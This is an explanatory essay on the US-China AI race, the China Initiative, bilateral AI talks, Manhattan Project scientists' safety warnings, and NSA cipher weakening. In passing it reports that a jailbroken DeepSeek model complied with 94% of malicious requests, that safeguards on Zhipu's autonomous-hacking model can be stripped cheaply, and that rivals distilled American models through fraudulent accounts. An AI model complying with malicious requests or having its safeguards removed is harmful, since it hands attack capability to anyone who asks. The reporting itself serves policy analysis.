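China's published plans aim for leadership in AI, mostly by putting it to use. In a 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030, and covers areas such as industry, science and public services. Neither plan sets a date or a budget for superintelligence.

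The clearest hint of a higher ambition came in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. In the same sentence, the Politburo told officials to guard against the risks.

Chinese company leaders are more explicit. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was artificial superintelligence.

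Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American competitors. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested well over $300 billion in 2025 alone, much of it in datacentres. State finance narrows the gap somewhat. The Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years for companies throughout the AI supply chain.

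China's armed forces want AI. In their doctrine, they expect warfare to become "intelligentized". In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, for helping to modernize the Chinese military. The Pentagon also buys AI from American companies. Military use is evidence of an arms competition, but not necessarily of a race to superintelligence, because an army may only want better drones and translation.

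American intelligence agencies judged in their 2025 threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This claim is about influence, and it is compatible with a plan to sell AI to the world instead of building a superintelligence before anyone else.

Beijing's decision to hold back most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had approved is some of the best evidence that China is not sprinting toward superintelligence. If Beijing expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years, it would probably have taken the chips. It may instead be preparing for a race lasting decades, in which case it might prefer to build up its own chip industry.

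### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

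The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. Small American phone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from their networks. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast because anybody can download, adapt and rename it, and build it into another product.

Some of the committees' evidence supports the claim that China is close behind. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had appeared five months earlier, and its maker thought it too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI estimated that China had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, so China may be closer in hacking than in AI generally.

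The committees also report that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese companies had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. A company that depends on distillation can stay close behind the developers it copies but may find it hard to overtake them.

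The report discusses market share more than superintelligence. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of using cheap exports to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. This looks like a race for customers. If Beijing believed its best models would soon give it military dominance, it would have good reason to keep them secret rather than let companies give them away. It has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Doing so would greatly strengthen the case that it is racing for strategic advantage.

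Companies can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of data reaching China, but they warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. In August, Chinese industry experts had called the inquiry politically motivated and warned that it would raise American companies' costs, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

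### Would China neglect safety?

Much of China's security assessment for public chatbots concerns political content, but Chinese officials also discuss the dangers that worry AI safety advocates. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and its government-backed AI safety framework of September 2025 listed loss of human control as a risk. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that included testing their models for dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks.

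Chinese companies' conduct is less reassuring. CAISI, the American government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI was judging a rival country's product and may have been biased, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety, although no American company did better than a C+.

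Zhipu's release of its hacking model is more serious. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China say anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu therefore gave everyone an ability that an American company had kept from general release that spring.

In China, as in the United States, official concern about safety does not reliably restrain companies. Chinese regulators have more power than American ones to intervene before a release, but they have used it more consistently against forbidden speech than against dangerous capabilities. A country that wanted to persuade China to do better would have to ask for a specific change, such as testing open-weight models for hacking ability before release, rather than for concern about safety in general.

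### Lasting dominance and the cost of slowing down

No country has superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence about whether the first to have it would dominate the others. The main argument for dominance is that AI systems could improve AI research, so a small lead would grow. So far, however, rivals have caught up quickly. Zhipu needed five months to match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, and the United States did not disable China's defences in the meantime. Mythos is far from superintelligence, so this is stronger evidence against lasting leads in today's AI than against a sudden advantage later.

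The danger of slowing down depends on how long the delay lasts and what the rival does during it. If China is five months behind and continues at its usual pace while the United States pauses for a year, China would catch up after five months and be seven months ahead when the pause ends.

Suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying American models. It could still catch up in five months, because it could copy the existing models. But for the other seven months it would have no more advanced models to copy, so it would move at half speed and finish only three and a half months ahead. The one-half figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much Chinese companies gain from copying, and they might learn to innovate faster once they had to.

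Being a few months behind China would be unpleasant for the United States, but it would be fatal only if China could gain a lasting advantage in that time. The claim that slowing down is fatal therefore depends on the claim about lasting dominance, which has the least evidence behind it. Supporters of a race can reply that even a small chance of permanent defeat justifies hurrying. But a small chance of losing control of AI is an equally good reason to wait, so the decision requires comparing the two risks.

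Many safety measures, such as a review before release, would not require pausing training. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work to make AI safer both on its own and with other countries.

### How race talk becomes racial

Kerry McInerney studied the language of the supposed race in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). Over 2022 and 2023 she used daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition" to select relevant articles, mainly from the United States, and examined how they described China. She did not study Chinese AI or Chinese politics.

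McInerney argues that American writers often turn a dispute between governments into a clash of civilizations. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called the contest a "value competition". One journalist attributed China's supposed advantage partly to Confucius, and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls on their liberties with "a docility that surprises Western observers". An American general suggested that the US military would use AI more ethically because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". If the two countries differ by nature, McInerney argues, cooperation seems hopeless, whereas a dispute over chips or data leaves more to negotiate.

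McInerney also finds traces of the "Yellow Peril", an old racist fear that people from Asia would overrun the West, and calls the version now attached to AI the "Yellow Techno-Peril". Many Americans feared Japanese technology in a similar way during the 1980s. In 1982 two men from Detroit's car industry, angry about Japanese competition, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death.

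Her examples clearly show that such language exists. But she chose the articles for their relevance and did not compare them with a wider sample, so her method can't show how common the language is. Nor does it establish that racial imagery, rather than China's military growth or its theft of trade secrets, changed any particular policy.

McInerney regards criticism of the Chinese government's authoritarianism and violence as legitimate, but she wants critics to explain the government's conduct by its political and economic incentives instead of by Chinese culture. That distinction also matters for security policy. Chinese law can force companies to help intelligence agencies, but ancestry is very poor evidence that a researcher born in China is a spy.

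AI companies need to protect their models against spies, and Beijing sometimes puts pressure on people abroad through their relatives in China. But a company can ask everyone with access to model weights, wherever they were born, about foreign contracts, payments and threats. This would also catch an American who sold secrets for money.

### The China Initiative

Critics say the US Justice Department made this mistake on a large scale with its China Initiative, which it started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors soon also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants.

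In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the defendants in the 77 cases it identified had Chinese heritage, a figure McInerney cites. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Prosecutors had won convictions against about a quarter of the defendants by then, though many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad.

| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
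| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets | A jury convicted Xu in 2021; 20 years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist | Lying about ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, and tax offences | A jury convicted Lieber in 2021; two days in jail and six months of home confinement |
| Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding ties to a Beijing university from NASA | The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted Hu in 2021 |
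| Gang Chen, an MIT engineer | Hiding ties to China from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas chemist | Hiding work for a Chinese university | A jury convicted Tao on four counts in 2022; judges had overturned all of them by 2024 |

Xu's case shows that the espionage was real. Prosecutors did much worse in the academic cases. At Hu's trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information in the investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose the ties in question.

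The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no racial prejudice in its decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful impression that the department applied lower standards when prosecuting people with ties to China. Prosecutors could still pursue AI espionage without it. Two years after it ended, they charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage.

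The damage to American science was probably considerable. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer. But a 2024 brief from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions estimated that departures of scientists of Chinese origin rose by 75% after the programme began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

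The programme can't explain the whole increase. The pandemic began halfway through it, American visa rules became stricter, and Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories. Still, driving scientists away undermines the aim of staying ahead of China. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after accusing him of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. American AI companies employ many Chinese researchers and would have even more to lose if they were driven away.

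### Talks between declared rivals

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the Beijing summit in May, specialists called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The AI talks planned for September were to be the first such dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

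On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. American officials kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue.

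The written statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council are nearly identical, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese statement uses "AI". Both versions appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

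Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the leaders met there on November 19, he announced that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said competition would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview he called for American companies to keep their lead.

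| Agreement | What the governments wrote down | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both published the agreement in September | How much each side will reveal about its tests |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both published the agreement in September | Who will staff it, and what happens after a warning |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No written statement after the talks contained it, according to Voice of America | How it will work and which decisions it covers |

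The 2026 military agreement covers more than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, but it is less well documented. In 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has explained how the 2026 agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer approves an operation and leaves the rest to machines.

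These talks show that governments which treat AI as a contest between nations can still cooperate on it, contrary to the strongest claim of some critics. Washington restricted China's access to chips in other countries three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met. Rivalry may even have encouraged them to talk, because a country that fears its rival's AI has more reason to want a warning when that AI gets out of control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

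The talks are compatible with the more modest claim that most critics make. Sears's theory predicts that rival powers will do too little about a shared danger, not that they will do nothing. Warning each other about accidents slows neither country down. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's call also required little sacrifice, since the country that is behind loses least from rules that restrain the leader. The critics would find it much harder to explain an agreement by either government to delay a powerful model and let the other verify the delay, because that government would be giving up something it wanted.

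## What happened to scientists' safety concerns in the atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for the United States during the Second World War, is the obvious precedent for a secret government AI project. Some of its scientists feared an accident that could kill everybody, and others feared that dropping the bomb on a city would start an arms race. Their leaders investigated the risk of an accident at once but gave much less attention to the warnings about an arms race.

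### Fear of a German bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists soon realized that this might start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, worried that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter alerting President Roosevelt. In Britain the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one, so Britain should start work on a bomb even if it never meant to attack with it.

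In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) considers the race to beat Germany to the bomb reasonable given what the scientists knew. But Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme by 1942, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Secrecy also began with the scientists. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. The Germans got their own measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Civilian science administrators also limited each person to the information their job required. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that this helped convince the armed forces that scientists could keep secrets.

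In October 1941 Roosevelt reserved policy on the bomb for a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a big mistake because some of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences came from scientists.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, led a small group studying possible bomb designs. One member, Edward Teller, noticed that an explosion would reach temperatures never before seen on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

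Such a reaction can spread only if the burning air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, for instance as radiation. The group calculated that it would die out, and Teller agreed. Los Alamos physicists wrote up a fuller calculation after the war and found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature far higher than an atomic bomb could produce in the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists had ruled out ignition by the first test, on July 16, 1945, and that Fermi was joking when he took bets on it.

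This is good evidence that a safety concern can survive in a secret project. Teller raised it, his superiors took it seriously, and excellent physicists checked it. But secrecy ruled out outside review, and those checking it wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord points out that Los Alamos later made a serious mistake in a somewhat similar calculation. Its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord thinks one team should have argued against going ahead and another should have repeated the analysis independently.

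The answer was also convenient for the project's leaders, and nobody knows what they would have done with an ambiguous answer while they thought they were racing Hitler. The three-in-a-million limit that *Superintelligence Strategy* attributes to Compton comes from a 1959 interview, so it is weak evidence of how anyone made the decision during the war.

Secrecy could also cause ordinary accidents. Quist reports that compartmentalizing information allegedly almost led to an uncontrolled chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers who don't know what they are handling can't judge how much of it they can safely keep in one place.

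### Bohr and Rotblat

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. In 1944 he seemed to persuade Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. That September the two leaders agreed that officials should investigate Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project to deter a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and he asked to leave.

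Security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily showed that the story was false. The chief of intelligence conceded this but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once a German bomb looked impossible. Colleagues most often told Rotblat that they stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The order to keep quiet prevented open debate, though debate might not have produced many more resignations, since Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the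 work.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project continued. Later that month Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars it had spent.

On June 11 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a longer warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States revealed the bomb. The scientists thought other nations might catch up in three or four years. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking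 international control. If control looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to delay even the demonstration, so that the race would start later and the American lead would grow.

Franck took the report to Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report.

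The scientists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence directly advised Stimson's committee on the bomb. As its Science Panel (1945), they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used, but they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Szilard tried again with a petition. His first version, dated July 3, opposed any use of the bomb in that phase of the war. The milder version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed. The army halted the petition at Oak Ridge as a security risk, and Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Museum's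 *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Some signers insisted on sending the petition through official channels. Szilard, in *Reminiscences*, regrets having agreed, and the editors' notes explain why:

| Date in 1945 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 19 | Szilard sends the petition to Compton |
| July 24 | Compton sends it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and urges speed |
| July 25 | Nichols delivers it to Groves; the same day, the army orders the air force to drop the first bomb after about August 3 |
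| August 1 | Groves has it delivered to Stimson's office |
| August 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima while Truman is at sea |

Truman never saw it. In 1946 the secretary of Stimson's committee wrote that forwarding it would have served "no useful purpose", because the proper authorities had already settled the question. (Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but these records show a different route.)

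Truman decided to use the bomb without learning that dozens of the people who built it objected. He might well have used it even if he had known, since his advisers wanted to and the scientists disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 scientists at Chicago, the most popular option was a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender.

After the war, officials used secrecy to hide the disagreement. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, Groves had it classified again. An intelligence officer suggested that publication might lead readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. Censors also removed political passages from the Franck Report before its publication in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, recovered one sentence the censors had inked out, which warned that a surprise attack might make other nations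 see America as "a nascent Germany".

Groves began looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left their jobs. Ord writes that Groves fired many of them, though the laboratories were also reducing staff because the war had ended.

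### Civilian control, with secrecy

The scientists did much better once they could argue in public. In autumn 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military great influence over atomic energy. The department had asked scientists not to discuss the bomb, and they assumed this was to protect diplomatic talks. Then Compton told them that the department wanted the bill passed without "unnecessary discussions" in Congress.

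A House committee held a single day of hearings on the bill and heard only supporters. Szilard went to the newspapers and lobbied in Washington with another physicist, Edward Condon. Public pressure forced the committee to hold a second day of hearings, and the bill never reached a vote in the full House.

Truman signed a different bill, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on August 1. It gave the laboratories, factories and bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed the Senate's approval. The commission kept almost all the weapons under Truman, but the military obtained nearly all of them starting under Eisenhower, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

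The scientists lost on secrecy. An early draft of the Act had left basic science open, but news of Soviet spying made Congress more cautious. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their materials or using those materials for power, unless the commission released it. Specialists call such information "born classified", because a new idea becomes secret as soon as somebody has it, even outside government. Disclosing it with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate anyone who wanted access.

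### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control while Congress was still debating the Act. Experts working for the State Department, with Oppenheimer as their leading scientist, wanted an international authority to own uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere. Inspectors would then not have to judge what a country intended to do with its own plant, because merely having one would break the agreement.

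The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. It also objected to losing its veto and to intrusive inspections by a body that America's allies would probably dominate. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

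Sears counts this as a case in which an appeal to humanity failed because of national rivalry. Franck and colleagues had thought only mistrust could prevent an agreement, which was probably too hopeful. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, and his spies had supplied American designs. Bohr's approach might have failed for the same reasons, though Ord thinks there was little to lose by trying it.

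The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Szilard and most of the younger scientists had predicted it would need no more than five years. Bush, Compton and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had guessed perhaps fifteen, and Byrnes had settled on an estimate of seven to fifteen. American policy therefore relied on a monopoly that ended much sooner than its leaders expected.

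### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The following January, Truman ordered work to go ahead. The advisers were able to give unwelcome advice, but Oppenheimer's opposition was later used against him.

The government suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges concerned his communist friends and relatives, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and his changing accounts of a wartime incident in which a friend had sounded him out about passing secrets to the Soviets. A board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired.

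When the Atomic Energy Commission denied Robert Oppenheimer a security clearance in 1954, its majority cited his character and associations rather than his advice on the hydrogen bomb. He had misled security officers, but other scientists could see that opposing a weapon might become part of a security case. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process was flawed.

### One agency to promote and regulate

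The Atomic Energy Commission also had a conflict of interest. Under the 1946 Act it made bombs, encouraged research and set safety standards for the people it licensed. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. The commission then had to help a new industry grow while deciding whether each plant was safe.

Critics soon complained that the commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety. In 1956 its safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit would not endanger the public. The commission approved construction and at first kept their report from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In the early 1970s small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors, and experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that its rules were too lax.

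In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving research and weapons to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The separation helped but did not change attitudes at once. A presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident found that the old commission's emphasis on promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator.

### What insiders achieved later

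Some scientists working inside the weapons program made the weapons safer. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and found a single American soldier guarding aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. He promoted coded locks, now called permissive action links, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. Unlike Franck, Agnew was asking for something his superiors already had reason to want, because the military did not want to lose its bombs.

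The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water required the work of scientists both inside and outside government. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test had sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat, who had left the weapons programme, used Japanese measurements to show that the bomb produced far more radioactive fallout than officials had admitted. Thousands of scientists signed a petition against testing, while government scientists worked out how to detect violations. Underground tests and the arms race continued after the treaty.

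No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence, moral revulsion and luck may all have contributed, so that record is weak evidence of whether the wartime project handled its scientists well. The arms race that Franck and colleagues predicted did happen. By the late 1960s the United States had stockpiled about 30,000 nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares people who see AGI coming to Szilard. Szilard helped start the atomic bomb project and then lost any say over its purpose. AI safety advocates who call for a government project could lose their say too, especially if security officials decide who may see their objections. The German case is also a reason to agree in advance on what to do if the rival turns out not to be racing.

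The American government owned the bomb project, and the 1946 Act made all bomb material state property, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and their researchers can move to a competitor. Millions of people outside these companies use the models and can find and publish faults, but almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project knew the bomb was being built. A secret AI project would lose much of this advantage, at least for its most advanced systems.

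AI is also harder to contain. Inspectors can measure uranium and guard the plants that enrich it. An AI version of the Baruch Plan could put datacentres under international control, but stolen model weights would be hard to recover. RAND also considers the difference between governing physical and non-physical assets an important limit on such comparisons.

Finally, an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended, whereas a bomb has to be set off. The closest parallel in the bomb project was Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere, which physicists could settle with a calculation. No comparable calculation exists for losing control of an AI system, so scientists in a secret AI project might have to ask for a delay based on worrying but inconclusive tests. There is no clear example of Manhattan Project leaders granting such a delay.

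## Do security agencies protect systems or keep them open to attack?

The NSA gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, often through vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. It also advises the American government and industry on keeping intruders out. The two jobs conflict because the NSA's targets and the people it protects mostly run the same software. Suppose the agency is using a flaw in Windows to read a foreign ministry's email. If it tells Microsoft, the fix protects American hospitals but also the ministry. If it keeps quiet, it can go on reading the email, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

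People who want security agencies to lead on AI point to the agencies' skill at hacking. How much that skill protects the public depends on what the agencies do with the weaknesses they know about, and there are fifty years of evidence on that.

### Ciphers the NSA strengthened and weakened

In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher for banks and civilian agencies, which the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA advised on the design and, according to its declassified history, wanted a 48-bit key. IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so cutting the key from 64 bits to 56 made trying every key 2^8 = 256 times easier. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day. Few organizations besides the NSA could have paid for one. In 1998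 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

Critics also wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables DES uses to scramble data, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published "differential cryptanalysis", an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and studies how the differences change. It broke several other ciphers easily but was of little practical use against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974, had chosen the tables to resist it, and had kept silent at the NSA's request. Coppersmith gave IBM most of the credit, while according to the NSA's history the agency helped to strengthen the tables.

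The NSA did something similar in 1995, when it made a small change to SHA, its own published method for computing digital fingerprints of files, and would not say why. Three years later two French researchers found an attack that worked on the original version but not on the new one.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with a warrant could combine the halves to decrypt calls. Each call carried a data field identifying the chip, with a 16-bit checksum to stop tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could find a fake field that passed the check after about 65,536 attempts, which took less than an hour, and then make calls that the police could not read. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the government gave up the plan.

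The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, to keep foreigners' communications readable. Companies could generally sell foreigners only products with 40-bit keys, so browser makers produced weak international versions. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but much software still supported the weak ciphers. In 2015, researchers found that this was still putting Americans at risk, because an attacker could trick many browsers into using the weak ciphers with about a third of secure websites, including the NSA's own.

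The most serious case is Dual_EC, a random number generator that the government standardized in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. A generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to compute both an output and the next state. Dual_EC did this with two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. In simplified form:

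- From the state s, the generator puts out s × Q and moves on to a new state, s × P.
- Someone who sees s × Q can't work out s, so the next state looks safe.
- But whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number d and set P = d × Q.
- That person can multiply the output by d, and d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P, which is the next state.

Anyone who knows d can therefore predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. The constants came from the NSA, which never showed that it had chosen them at random. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Few cryptographers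 doubt that the NSA has d, though nobody outside the agency has proved it.

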